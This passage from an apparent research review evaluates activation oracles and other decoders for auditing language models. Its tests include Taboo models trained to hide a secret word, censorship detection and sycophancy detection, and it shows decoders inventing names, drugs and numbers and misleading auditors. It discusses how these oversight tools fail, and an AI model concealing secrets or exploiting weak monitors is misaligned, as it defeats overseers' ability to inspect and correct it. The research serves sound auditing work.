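The sample is tiny, and the researchers chose examples in which their own method scored at least as well as the other three. Still, the origin of one answer is fairly clear. Where the name was missing, the activation oracle wrote "NAME_1", the placeholder that a public collection of chatbot conversations uses for people's names. The training texts include requests from that collection. The researchers removed requests that begin with such a placeholder, but some of the rest contain one later in the text. One example in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is a question about the origins of the name "NAME_1", and its reference answer repeats the placeholder. The clinical summaries don't contain it, so the activation oracle most likely learned it in training as a common way to refer to a person.

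Two decoders gave Ms Montgomery the name "Smith", which is the kind of name the derivation predicts, but none of the decoders gave it to the patient who really was called Smith. This counts against the simplest version of the account, in which a decoder has one stock name for everybody. The stock name may depend on what else the activation conveys, such as the patient's sex or age.

The initials for Mrs Wicks are harder to explain. Three decoders wrote G or GD, and so did the researchers' own decoder, which is never given a question. The researchers infer that something in the activation corresponds to these letters, although the letters don't match her name. This is plausible, but all four decoders are built on the same Llama model and trained on the same texts, so they could also all tend to write those initials in notes about a depressed older woman.

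The decoders also invented medications. All three question-trained decoders reported that the 17-year-old Mr Smith was taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and LatentQA also gave it to Mrs Wicks. Neither summary mentions it. Mr Smith's complaint was chest pain, but every decoder wrote a sore throat or a fever. His summary ends with a statement that he has not had a flu vaccine this year, and the activation comes from the end of that sentence. The decoders may have picked up something about flu and added its usual symptoms. If so, the invented complaint is partly based on the real text, whereas warfarin is probably just a medication that appeared often in training.

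An earlier decoder from the same team offers more examples. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained an adapter to rebuild a whole passage from the activation at its last token, with no question involved. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered about half of the words. It often kept the form of a passage and replaced the name:

- A page listing people called Rob James became one for Mark Jones, also with an entry for a singer.
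- The actor Stanley Fields became the actor John Allen.
- The Scottish churchman William Robertson Nicoll became a minister called John Duncan.

The decoder does the same with years. In three of the printed examples, it wrote 1840 where the text has 1825, 1842 or 1843. A round year near the middle of the plausible range is a sensible guess if the activation conveys only "nineteenth century", but three examples are too few to show that the decoder defaults to 1840.

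*Rep2Text* reports a score for how well its decoder preserves people, places and other entities, but the score doesn't measure how often the names are right. The judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave full marks when Mark Jones replaced Rob James, and 0.8 out of 1 when John Allen replaced Stanley Fields. The judge evidently rewarded a name of the right kind, so the decoder gets most of the marks by guessing, and the score hides placeholder filling.

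The same decoder can sometimes recover a name from a single activation, at least when the text is short. Given a made-up clinical note of at most 16 tokens, it reproduced "A. Rogers, 71, admitted for pneumonia", but in another note it changed Karen J. to "Kaplan, M." It recovers a steadily smaller share of the exact words as passages get longer. On a standard measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.62 for passages of 8 tokens and 0.36 for passages of 64. Its score for the topic fell much less, from 0.93 to 0.82. The clinical summaries are between 8 and 64 tokens long, so it isn't surprising that the decoder lost the names.

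### Rebuilding the text before answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* proposes a different kind of decoder, called AVPO, which separates describing the activation from answering the question. It works as follows:

1. An adapter and a decoder, together called the inverter, learn to reproduce the source text from its last activation. They never see a question.
2. The inverter writes eight different reconstructions for each training activation.
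3. Qwen3-32B answers a gist question and a detail question from each reconstruction and marks the answers against the source text, which gives the scores G and D. A third score, A, measures how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the source. The total is R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A.
4. The best and worst reconstructions form a preference pair if their totals differ by more than 0.2.
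5. The inverter trains on these pairs, and the cycle can then start again with new reconstructions.
6. To use the finished system, a separate copy of Qwen3-32B reads the reconstruction and answers questions from it, without access to the activation or the source text.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on comparisons. With z⁺ as the better text, z⁻ as the worse one, π as the inverter's probabilities and π₀ as its probabilities before the current round, the loss for one pair is

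−log σ( β · [ log π(z⁺ | h)/π₀(z⁺ | h) − log π(z⁻ | h)/π₀(z⁻ | h) ] )

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the better text gains probability relative to the worse one. The comparison turns out to be essential. In a trial with a smaller model, training on the better texts alone raised the gist score only from 0.254 to 0.257, while one round of DPO raised it to 0.334.

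*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already shown that, on some common tests, having a separate model answer from a reconstruction works about as well as decoding the activation directly. This suggests that those tests mainly measure how much of the input an activation retains. AVPO is limited by design to text inversion, but an auditor can inspect the reconstruction to see what an answer was based on.

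On the clinical summaries, AVPO invented far fewer names:

| AVPO | Name right | Name invented | Age right | Sex right | Complaint | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| After four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.12 |

### Better recovery or more abstention

When AVPO avoids a false name, it almost always does so by giving no name. It gave none for 94% of the summaries before preference training and 87% afterwards. When the final version gave a name, it was right about 3 times in 13, compared with about 1 in 11 for LatentQA. The apparent improvement rests on only seven or eight correct answers about at most ten patients.

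Preference training can't be the reason for the low rate of invented names, since the rate was lower before that training than after it. The rewards also do little to encourage leaving out a wrong name. For the detail score, the judge gives zero to a wrong name and zero to an answer that the information is missing. The score for names and numbers is

A = 2 × (number of matches) / (number in the source + number in the reconstruction)

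Suppose the source contains Alice, Paris and 2024. A reconstruction with Alice and London scores 2/(3 + 2) = 0.4, and dropping London raises this to 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5. But a reconstruction with only London scores zero, and so does one with no names at all. Dropping a wrong name therefore raises the reward only when the reconstruction also contains a correct name or number.

Much of the difference probably comes from the model that answers the questions. When a reconstruction contains no name, Qwen3-32B answers that the name is not mentioned. In the first table, it invented no names even when given no text. The question-trained decoders have no separate model to answer for them, and their training never included that answer. The test therefore compares methods of answering as well as methods of decoding.

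Placeholder filling may also explain why the reconstructions leave out names. For Ms Montgomery, the inverter wrote "A 45 year old female presented to the clinic". Published case reports describe patients this way, without names, and the training data included scientific abstracts. If the activation conveys only a middle-aged woman with certain symptoms, the most likely text about her has no name. Wikipedia articles about people, by contrast, begin with a name, and the *Rep2Text* decoder filled in Mark Jones and John Allen without being asked a question. A direct question adds a cue because it implies that there is a name to give, but removing the question may not prevent invention when that kind of text normally contains a name.

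AVPO still invents other details. Mrs Wicks had trouble sleeping after her son's death, but before preference training the inverter wrote that she had two years of worsening difficulty swallowing. In another test, the researchers decoded a question about whether to take a herb that supposedly cures all illnesses. The inverter at first wrote about a supplement called NeuroBoost, a name that isn't in the source. After preference training, it wrote about an unnamed "new health product", which is vaguer and closer to the truth. The clinical test counted only invented names, so its figures of 6% and 10% don't measure how often the reconstructions contain false symptoms or medications.

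AVPO does recover more of the general meaning than the other decoders. On ordinary test texts from the same sources as the training data, its average score for gist and detail questions was 0.608 after four rounds, compared with 0.492 for UAV. Qwen3-32B scored those answers and had also supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain could come from fitting how that model scores answers. But GPT-4.1-mini scored a separate test on 250 harmful requests, and AVPO was again best at identifying what the user wanted, with 0.77 against 0.66 for UAV. In the clinical test, AVPO's scores for recovering the additional finding were about three times those of the best other decoder, but were only 0.11 and 0.12.

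These gains don't extend to exact names and numbers, which decoders tend to invent. In the trial with the smaller model, preference training raised the gist and detail scores, but the score for matching names and numbers was 0.232 before it and 0.228 after.

Preference training also made the reconstructions more repetitive and longer. Before it, 0.6% of them were highly repetitive, meaning at least half of their four-token sequences were repeats. After four rounds the share was 28.4%, and it reached 55.5% when the larger model Mistral-Small-24B decoded its own activations. The average length rose from 27 to 49 words.

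In the clinical test, accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70% after preference training, the same as Qwen3-32B scored with no text. Accuracy on age fell from 49% to 27%. The researchers suggest that the rewards rarely concerned such attributes, so preference training did little to preserve them. Answers that leave out the sex also count as wrong, so part of that drop may come from omissions rather than false statements. Either way, anyone using AVPO to recover a patient's age or sex would do better to stop before preference training.

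### A control with unrelated activations

An auditor can check "Smith" much as with the Sillok, by asking the decoder for the patient's name as usual but giving it an activation that can't contain the name.

The published tests come close to this. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* ran its question-trained decoder with no activation at all. The decoder still did much better than an untrained one on questions about things like tone and topic, but remained weak on specific facts. Training on questions evidently taught it what answers usually look like. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of their *Rep2Text* decoder on activations paired with the wrong texts, and its score for matching sequences of words fell from 0.474 to 0.076. Both results show that the decoders depend on the activation for much of their accuracy. But the researchers measured only how well the outputs matched the correct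 text and didn't report which wrong names appeared, so the tests can't distinguish stock names from other wrong names.

A full control would need several kinds of substitute activation. An activation from an unrelated text, such as a football report, would reveal names that the decoder produces for any text. An average of many activations would lose most of what is particular to each text, but it may be unlike any activation in the decoder's training data and could produce odd answers for that reason alone. The most informative substitute is probably an activation from a text about another patient of the same sex and similar age, because it would reveal names that the decoder generally gives such patients, which a football report might miss. The sampling settings should stay the same throughout, since they affect how often a stock name appears.

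The comparison would also show how much to trust a name. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a decoder answers "Smith" for 35% of the summaries about Mr Smith and for 30% of those about the other nine patients. If each of the ten patients is equally likely, the probability that an answer of "Smith" is correct is

0.1 × 0.35 / (0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 0.11

which is hardly better than the 0.10 we started with. If the decoder answered "Smith" for only 1% of the other patients, the same calculation would give about 0.80. The name would then be good evidence, even though the decoder still missed it in most of Mr Smith's summaries.

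We can't tell from the control whether an activation holds a name that the decoder fails to recover. Testing this would take another method, such as a probe trained to distinguish the ten patients, and the clinical study didn't include one.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran this kind of check in their Taboo experiment by counting how often each model's secret word appeared in the descriptions of the other models. Most words rarely did. But for the models based on Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret word. A description counted if any of its four samples contained the word. "Song" was also common. The researchers attribute the decoder's apparent success at finding these two words to how often it wrote them regardless of the secret word.

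## Fictional people with shuffled facts: answers from the decoder's own knowledge

Testing a decoder on unrelated activations exposes answers like "book" and "Smith", which it gives regardless of the activation. The test would not expose an answer that the decoder infers from the input text. For example, a decoder might recover the name Mohammad Aziz from an activation and report that the man comes from Pakistan, then report Brazil for an activation about Maria Silva. The answers change with the activation, as genuine readings would, but the decoder may have read only the names and supplied the countries from its own knowledge.

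In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (ICML 2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these cases apart. They call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states reveals it and ordinary prompting does not. An auditor usually has the input text already and can ask any capable model what can be inferred from it, so a decoder that only reports on the text adds little.

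### A baseline without activations

Li and colleagues began with a test that earlier papers had used to show that decoders work. Each item links a subject to a fact, such as the United States to the dollar. The target model reads a text that mentions the subject, and the decoder has to name the fact. The researchers compared two decoders, Patchscopes and one trained on LatentQA, with a baseline in which the same model received the input text and the question but no activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact:

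| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The decoders still relied on the activations for the subject, since they had no other source for it. But each decoder started as a copy of its target, so it could link the United States to the dollar whether or not the target had done so, and we can't tell from the test which model made the link.

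Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report an early trial of a similar baseline in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They trained a model on the oracle's task but gave it all the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They are not confident enough in this result to treat it as strong evidence. They argue that if it held up on all tasks, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains or for auditing a different model, but not for monitoring.

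A text-only baseline has no access to facts that exist only in a fine-tuned target's weights. Li and colleagues therefore created some.

### Three sets of invented people

The resulting dataset, PersonaQA, works as follows:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game.
2. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on these texts.
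3. The target reads "My name is" followed by one of the names. The researchers copy its activations from this sentence, which states none of the six facts.
4. The decoder, which has never seen the biographies, completes a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". Its answer counts as right if the correct fact appears in the first 20 tokens.

In the original version, each person's facts are plausible for their name. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but reassigns the facts among the people, so a name no longer helps in guessing the facts. PersonaQA-Fantasy uses invented words throughout. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

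These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 36% | 13% | 0% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| Original | Patchscopes | 17% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Original | LatentQA | 72% | 19% | 1% | 33% | 29% | 42% |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
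| Shuffled | LatentQA | 3% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Fantasy | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the original version, the LatentQA decoder named the right country twice as often as the text-only baseline, and with Ministral it scored 100% to the baseline's 3%. But the baseline was at a disadvantage because it tends to give long answers that don't reach the point within 20 tokens. Shuffling the facts cut the LatentQA decoder's score on countries from 72% to 3% with Llama and from 100% to 1% with Ministral. Beating a text-only baseline is therefore weak evidence of privileged information when the baseline answers in a different style.

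Luck probably accounts for most of Patchscopes' seemingly better results on sports and board games in the shuffled version. Patchscopes gets 32 guesses, one for each insertion layer, and only one has to be right. If each guess had a 1% chance of being right and the guesses were independent, at least one would be right 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28% of the time. An ordinary Llama model, given the same number of attempts but no activations, scored 19% on both, while Patchscopes scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games.

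The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested whether the fantasy target had learned its facts and found that it recalled 50% to 92% of them, depending on the type. They conclude that decoders may be limited to their own knowledge. The zeros could also have a narrower cause, since a decoder whose training never included the word "zephyrball" would struggle to produce it even from an activation that encoded it. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its facts use ordinary words that any decoder can produce.

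### What the decoder reports about Mohammad Aziz

Mohammad Aziz is one of the 72 people. In the original version he comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and Kashmiri chai, listens to classical music, follows cricket and plays Scrabble. In the shuffled version he comes from France. His favourite food and drink are Argentine barbecue and pisco sours, and he likes alternative rock, skiing and the board game Ticket to Ride.

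The shuffled target read "My name is Mohammad Aziz" after training on 500 texts that made him French. A decoder that reported what this model had learned would answer "France". One that recovered the name and relied on ordinary associations would answer "Pakistan". Li and colleagues scored the LatentQA decoder's answers about the shuffled target against both sets of facts:

| Answer matches | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
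|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the target learned | 3% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| What suits the name | 94% | 17% | 3% | 49% | 36% | 42% |

The decoder would almost certainly place Aziz in Pakistan. It named the expected country more often for this target than for the one that had learned those countries, where it did so 72% of the time. If it had been reading the taught facts, it should have named the expected country less often for this target.

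This isn't the same as placeholder filling, because here the activation does convey a name, and the name points strongly to one answer. Such an association can outweigh a real trace of the taught fact. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds(France : Pakistan | name, trace) = odds(France : Pakistan | name) × p(trace | France) / p(trace | Pakistan)

where the trace is any part of the activation that reflects the taught country. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the name alone makes Pakistan 200 times as likely as France, and that the trace is 20 times as likely if the target learned "France". Pakistan is still ahead by 10 to 1, so a decoder that weighed all the evidence correctly would still give the wrong answer. Nothing in its training would have taught it to weigh the name less, because its examples came from an unmodified model.

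The same association can also make the decoder appear to read the target's activations. When the target has learned "Pakistan", the decoder gives the right answer whether it used the target's knowledge or its own. To check, an auditor can run the same sentence through the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the decoder still answers "Pakistan", the answer is not evidence of what the fine-tuning taught.

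The taught country may never have reached the activations. A model can store a fact in its weights without retrieving it every time it reads a name, and "My name is Mohammad Aziz" isn't a question about where he comes from. The activations also came from the first half of the network. The low scores therefore don't prove that the decoder missed a fact in the activations. But "Pakistan" is a wrong report of what the target had learned, whatever the activations held.

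### Decoders that know more than the target

Li and colleagues next changed the decoder's knowledge. They made a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The target had learned all 200, and they fine-tuned the decoder on 160 of them before its LatentQA training. On the remaining 40 people, the LatentQA decoder averaged 24% over the six attributes, after scoring zero earlier, and Patchscopes averaged 35%.

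A simple linear probe averaged 25% on the same task. If the ten answers were equally common, guessing would give about 10%, so the activations probably held some of the taught facts. It is less clear why the decoder improved, because its extra training had taught it the possible answers as well as facts about individual people, so it could now guess "zephyrball" and sometimes be right.

The researchers then replaced the target with an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the fantasy world, and they used names that only the decoder had learned. A decoder that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but the LatentQA decoder averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. The activations needed to carry only the name, and the decoder could supply the rest. In a real audit, someone reading those answers would wrongly attribute the decoder's knowledge to the target.

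Another experiment tested Patchscopes on the shuffled people, using activations from the first ten layers. When only the target had learned the shuffled facts, 2% to 3% of the answers were right, the same as when neither model had learned them. When both the target and the decoder had learned them, accuracy was 19% to 35%.

In a reversed version of the task, a decoder recovered something it couldn't have supplied itself. The target read someone's shuffled attributes, followed by "Their name is", and the decoder had to give the name. When reading the target's last layers, a decoder trained on the original facts got part of the name right up to 14% of the time, although it never got a full name. When the target had also learned only the original facts, the score was zero. Li and colleagues explain that the target was about to write the first name. Since both models came from the same base,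 the decoder's remaining layers could finish the computation. Simpler tools that read a model's next word from its activations could do the same.

A larger or stronger decoder can therefore do better for two reasons, which ordinary tests don't separate. It may extract more from an activation, but it also knows more about the world and can make better guesses from a partial reading. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* compares decoders of three sizes reading the same Llama-3.1-8B activations. UAV's average score fell from 0.492 with Llama itself as the decoder to 0.439 with Qwen3-4B and 0.374 with Qwen3-0.6B. The questions concerned ordinary texts, where such guesses are often right. Size isn't decisive either. After AVPO's preference training, the Qwen3-4B decoder scored slightly higher (0.624) than the Llama decoder.

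A decoder from another model family would help separate the two models' knowledge, but it also makes the activations harder to decode. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of fact, while a Llama decoder scored between 41% and 84%. Given a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, the Ministral decoder placed the dish's origin in Japan. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* had more success with its adapter, but its cross-model decoders still did worse on specific facts than decoders built on the target itself. They came much closer to them on questions about general meaning.

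### Later oracles and more varied training

LatentQA's training data may have encouraged guessing. Bauer and colleagues point out that it contains specific questions about complicated prompts, and that the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations. They replaced this dataset with questions about the target's reasoning, written so that the answers would be hard to infer from the preceding text. With the rest of the training unchanged, the oracle's overall chance-adjusted score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.310.

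Karvonen and colleagues argue that more varied training helps a decoder report what a target has learned. They tested this on their own 100-person version of the shuffled data because the original wasn't public. They trained their oracles only on unmodified models, then applied them without further training to copies that had learned the shuffled facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for an oracle trained on the full mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

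These results are better than the LatentQA decoder's in Li and colleagues' test, but the two studies used different data and models. We also can't learn much about the effect of varied training from the 35%, because the Claude oracles scored about the same with every training mixture. The evidence that variety helps comes from the open models. With Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept the number of examples at 400,000 and replaced some of the questions and answers with context prediction. The oracle improved on most tests, and it improved again when they used all one million examples.

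Some of the rise from 5% to 14% could still be luck. A trained oracle answers more directly, and a direct guess of "football" will match some people's shuffled sport. Running the same oracle on the unmodified model and scoring it against the same shuffled facts would measure how often that happens. The yes-or-no version of the test is less open to this objection because half of its statements are true and half are false, so an oracle that always gave the same answer would score 50%. In that version, the oracles clearly beat both Patchscopes and oracles trained only on the LatentQA data.

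It is also unclear how high a perfect decoder could score. The fine-tuned target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the facts may not be robustly encoded in the activations. If so, 14% could be a reasonable share of the information available to decode, but an auditor would still get a wrong answer, or none, about six times in seven.

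A test that changes only the target model gives stronger evidence that decoders can report privileged information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an NLA verbalizer to three Taboo models, all fine-tuned copies of the model the verbalizer was trained on. All three received the same user message, but each had a different secret word. At the positions where the text was identical, the verbalizer named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain three different answers, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time. As with "book", though, these figures mean little without the rate at which the verbalizer names each word for the other two models.

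Taboo may be an easier case than PersonaQA. Representing the secret word helps a Taboo model give hints in every conversation, whereas a PersonaQA model can process a name without retrieving the person's favourite drink. The secret word also has no competing association as strong as the one between the name Mohammad Aziz and Pakistan.

The same competition can occur in real audits. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* applied oracles to topics that Chinese models censor and found that the oracle's knowledge from pretraining dominated its answers. If such an oracle describes a censored event accurately, its answer is therefore not good evidence that the target was representing the event and withholding it.

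## Activation oracles pressed for specifics, and how to measure their confidence

Activation oracles attracted interest largely because they can recover secrets that researchers have trained a model to keep. In the Taboo test, Karvonen and colleagues used twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B, each with a different secret word, such as "moon" or "gold". They sent each copy a message demanding the word, and it replied without revealing it. They then gave the oracle the activations from that message and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?"

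The oracle succeeded 21% of the time, well above the 4% of the best earlier interpretability method and the 5% that always naming the same word would score. It also needed only a single question, while earlier methods took up to four steps, which researchers had tuned by hand for each task.

The oracle was still wrong about four times in five, and its accuracy depends heavily on which tokens and layers its activations come from. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions scored 4.4% when given activations from the whole message and 21.6% when given only the one from the token that opens the assistant's reply. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech trained an oracle for the newer Qwen3.6-27B that scored 6% on activations from halfway through the model and several times as much on those from three-quarters of the way through. An auditor usually can't pick the setting that works best,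 because that requires already knowing the secret word.

### Vague answers and invented details

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models. They wanted realistic settings instead of specially fine-tuned models. In most of the tests, Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing about a problem, and the oracle answered questions about what the model was unsure of or would do next.

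The researchers first put such questions to the oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning about maths, physics and logic. Claude Opus, acting as judge, rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. One of these, that the model was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, fits almost any arithmetic problem.

When the oracle did give details, they were often invented. In one problem, Qwen was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle when some are identical. The oracle reported that Qwen was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". The activations may have conveyed the type of problem, and the oracle seems to have filled in a familiar example, since textbooks often use that word to teach how to count arrangements with repeated items.

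Another problem was about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The oracle described the model as missing the number of fish caught on the first day and considering how many eggs the first and second hens had laid. It got only the general type of problem right, a word problem about counting.

A further test asked for a number. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen arithmetic expressions and had it answer without written reasoning. Before it wrote anything, they asked the oracle what number was coming. Here are four of the results:

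| Correct answer | Number the model is "about to produce" | Number it is "planning to answer" |
|---|---|---|
| −8369 | 10 | 12 |
| 909 | 10 | 12 |
| 2408 | 10 | 123456789 |
| 138 | 10 | no result given |

The oracle answered "10" regardless of the expression, though changing the question changed the answer. It gave the same stock numbers even for 1 + 1. Chalnev's decoder, which was trained differently and read a smaller Qwen model, also favoured 10 and 12 when decoding arithmetic.

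This test has two weaknesses. The researchers point out that the correct number might have ranked high among the oracle's likely answers, which they didn't check. Qwen may also not have worked out the longer expressions by that point, in which case the activations held no answer to find, though this is a much less plausible explanation for 1 + 1.

### Separating text inversion from other readings

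Even a correct and specific answer may come from text inversion. Suppose Qwen writes about modular arithmetic and then hesitates, and the oracle reports that Qwen is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected the uncertainty, or it may have recovered only the topic from the activations and taken the uncertainty from the question.

Text inversion is an obvious strategy for these oracles, because about 600,000 of their million training examples involve predicting the words before or after an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles first to reproduce the preceding text and then to answer questions. After two or three million examples of the first task, the oracles in one test tried to write out the preceding words instead of answering the question.

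One way to detect text inversion is to keep the words at the decoded tokens the same and change what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues did this with 25 pairs of problems. In one pair, the first version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the second gave only its floor area, so Qwen lacked information it needed. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from Qwen's reasoning and asked the oracle at each one whether Qwen was missing any information.

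| Problem | Words at the decoded tokens | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Written by the model | 59% |
| Incomplete | Written by the model | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The oracle apparently responded to the wording of the problems. The difference between 78% and 59% would on its own suggest that it could partly detect the gap, but that difference disappeared when the complete and incomplete problems used the same words. The oracle then gave both the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It identified what was missing at most once in 54 attempts.

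Even the apparent success would have been weak evidence. If half of all problems are incomplete, a "yes" from the oracle raises the probability that a given problem is incomplete from 50% to 0.78/(0.78 + 0.59), or about 57%. The activations at such neutral phrases may not encode the gap at all, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the oracle overlooked something.

The researchers ran a similar test on backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders its reasoning. They collected 2,300 such moments and asked the oracle what the model was about to reconsider. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

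They then took cases the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to backtrack. In one, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The decoded tokens, a full stop and "Wait", stayed the same. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the digits other than the last.

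The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 edited cases, kept its old answer in five, and changed to another wrong answer in two. In the eight correct cases, it must have used the activations, because the decoded tokens hadn't changed. But all eight answers repeated a word that appeared just before those tokens, so reading the previous sentence would have worked as well.

Bauer and colleagues argue that some of these tests make oracles look worse than they are. The reasons for backtracking may be spread over many tokens, and Jakkli and colleagues supplied the activations of only a few. On a backtracking test with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with fifty. With fifty, it outscored Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from having more text to recover.

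They also dispute the results on sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user. Jakkli and colleagues used ten prompts containing a hint about the user's preference that reliably flipped Qwen's answer, and ten without the hint. Qwen's reasoning never mentioned the hint. The researchers measured how well the oracle separated the two groups by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the oracle reached 0.60 at best. With only ten cases in each group, chance alone could easily produce that score.

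Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen's oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of what the activations contain. On their own sycophancy test, only 50% of the original oracle's written answers were right, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUROC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUROC, but an AUROC calculated from written answers would miss the information in these probabilities.

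Another experiment may explain why an oracle can succeed at Taboo but fail to report what a model is unsure about. Jakkli and colleagues added a small, constant vector representing pirates to Qwen's activations. Qwen's reply to a question about its day barely changed, and a language model given the reply detected nothing unusual. But the oracle described someone adventurous contemplating the mysteries of the sea.

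Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour may shift its activations in a similar way across inputs, and Jakkli and colleagues suggest that this makes specially trained test models easy to decode. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat. If a constant shift still accounts for much of the success on Taboo, the result is more relevant to auditing fine-tuned models than to finding out what an ordinary model is doing at a particular moment.

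### How a question supplies a cue

A question narrows the possible answers before the oracle uses the activation. "What information is missing?" implies that something is missing, and "Why did the assistant do this?" calls for a motive. If the activation doesn't determine the answer, the oracle can still write something that fits the question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and tested whether they could explain the assistant's answers. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle claimed that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the conversation.

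Small changes to a question's wording also moved the oracles' scores by about ten points in either direction. One version was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another was whether the assistant had answered that way "out of ethical concern". The second version already contains the auditor's suspected explanation, so the oracle only has to answer yes.

An oracle may not need the activations if the question names a topic it knows about. Jakkli and colleagues asked about three subjects that Chinese models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 answers with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. They suspect that training the oracle had also weakened its own censorship of these subjects.

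Descriptions written without a specific question avoid this problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, in one case Russian. The NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before that reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that these unprompted mentions are stronger evidence that the model took the user for a Russian speaker than a "yes" from an oracle asked that question, because the oracle could have guessed.

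As with the name "Smith", a claim is weaker evidence the more often the decoder would make it when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle answers "yes" to the question about Russian 60% of the time when the model represents the user as Russian, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A "yes" multiplies the odds that the model represents the user as Russian by only 1.5. If an unprompted description mentions Russian in 30% of the true cases and 1% of the others, it misses more true cases, but a mention multiplies the odds by 30.

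This advantage disappears for claims that a decoder often makes unprompted, and the NLA's reference to the Joseon Wangjo Sillok may have been one. Searching through many descriptions also weakens the evidence. If a false mention of Russian appears in 1% of descriptions and an auditor reads 200 independent ones, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A mention is stronger evidence if the auditor was already looking for it, or if such mentions appear much more often than in descriptions of comparable conversations.

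### Better questions and a stronger signal

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues published an improved recipe for training oracles, which they tested on Qwen3-8B. They scored the oracles on a set of tests called AObench, adjusting the results so that zero means no better than chance. The original recipe scored 0.244. They made four changes:

- **New questions.** The questions about the target's reasoning, which alone raised the score to 0.310, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It split the model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The answer had to be plausibly recoverable from the activations of the first part.
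- **The model's own text.** For the task of predicting nearby words, they replaced web pages with reasoning that the target model had written. On its own, this raised the score to 0.274.
- **Different layers.** Taking activations from layer 22 of 36, instead of layer 18, added 0.025. Using five neighbouring layers, from 21 to 25, added about 0.05.
- **A stronger signal.** They doubled the size of the vector that they add to the oracle's own activation, so that h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

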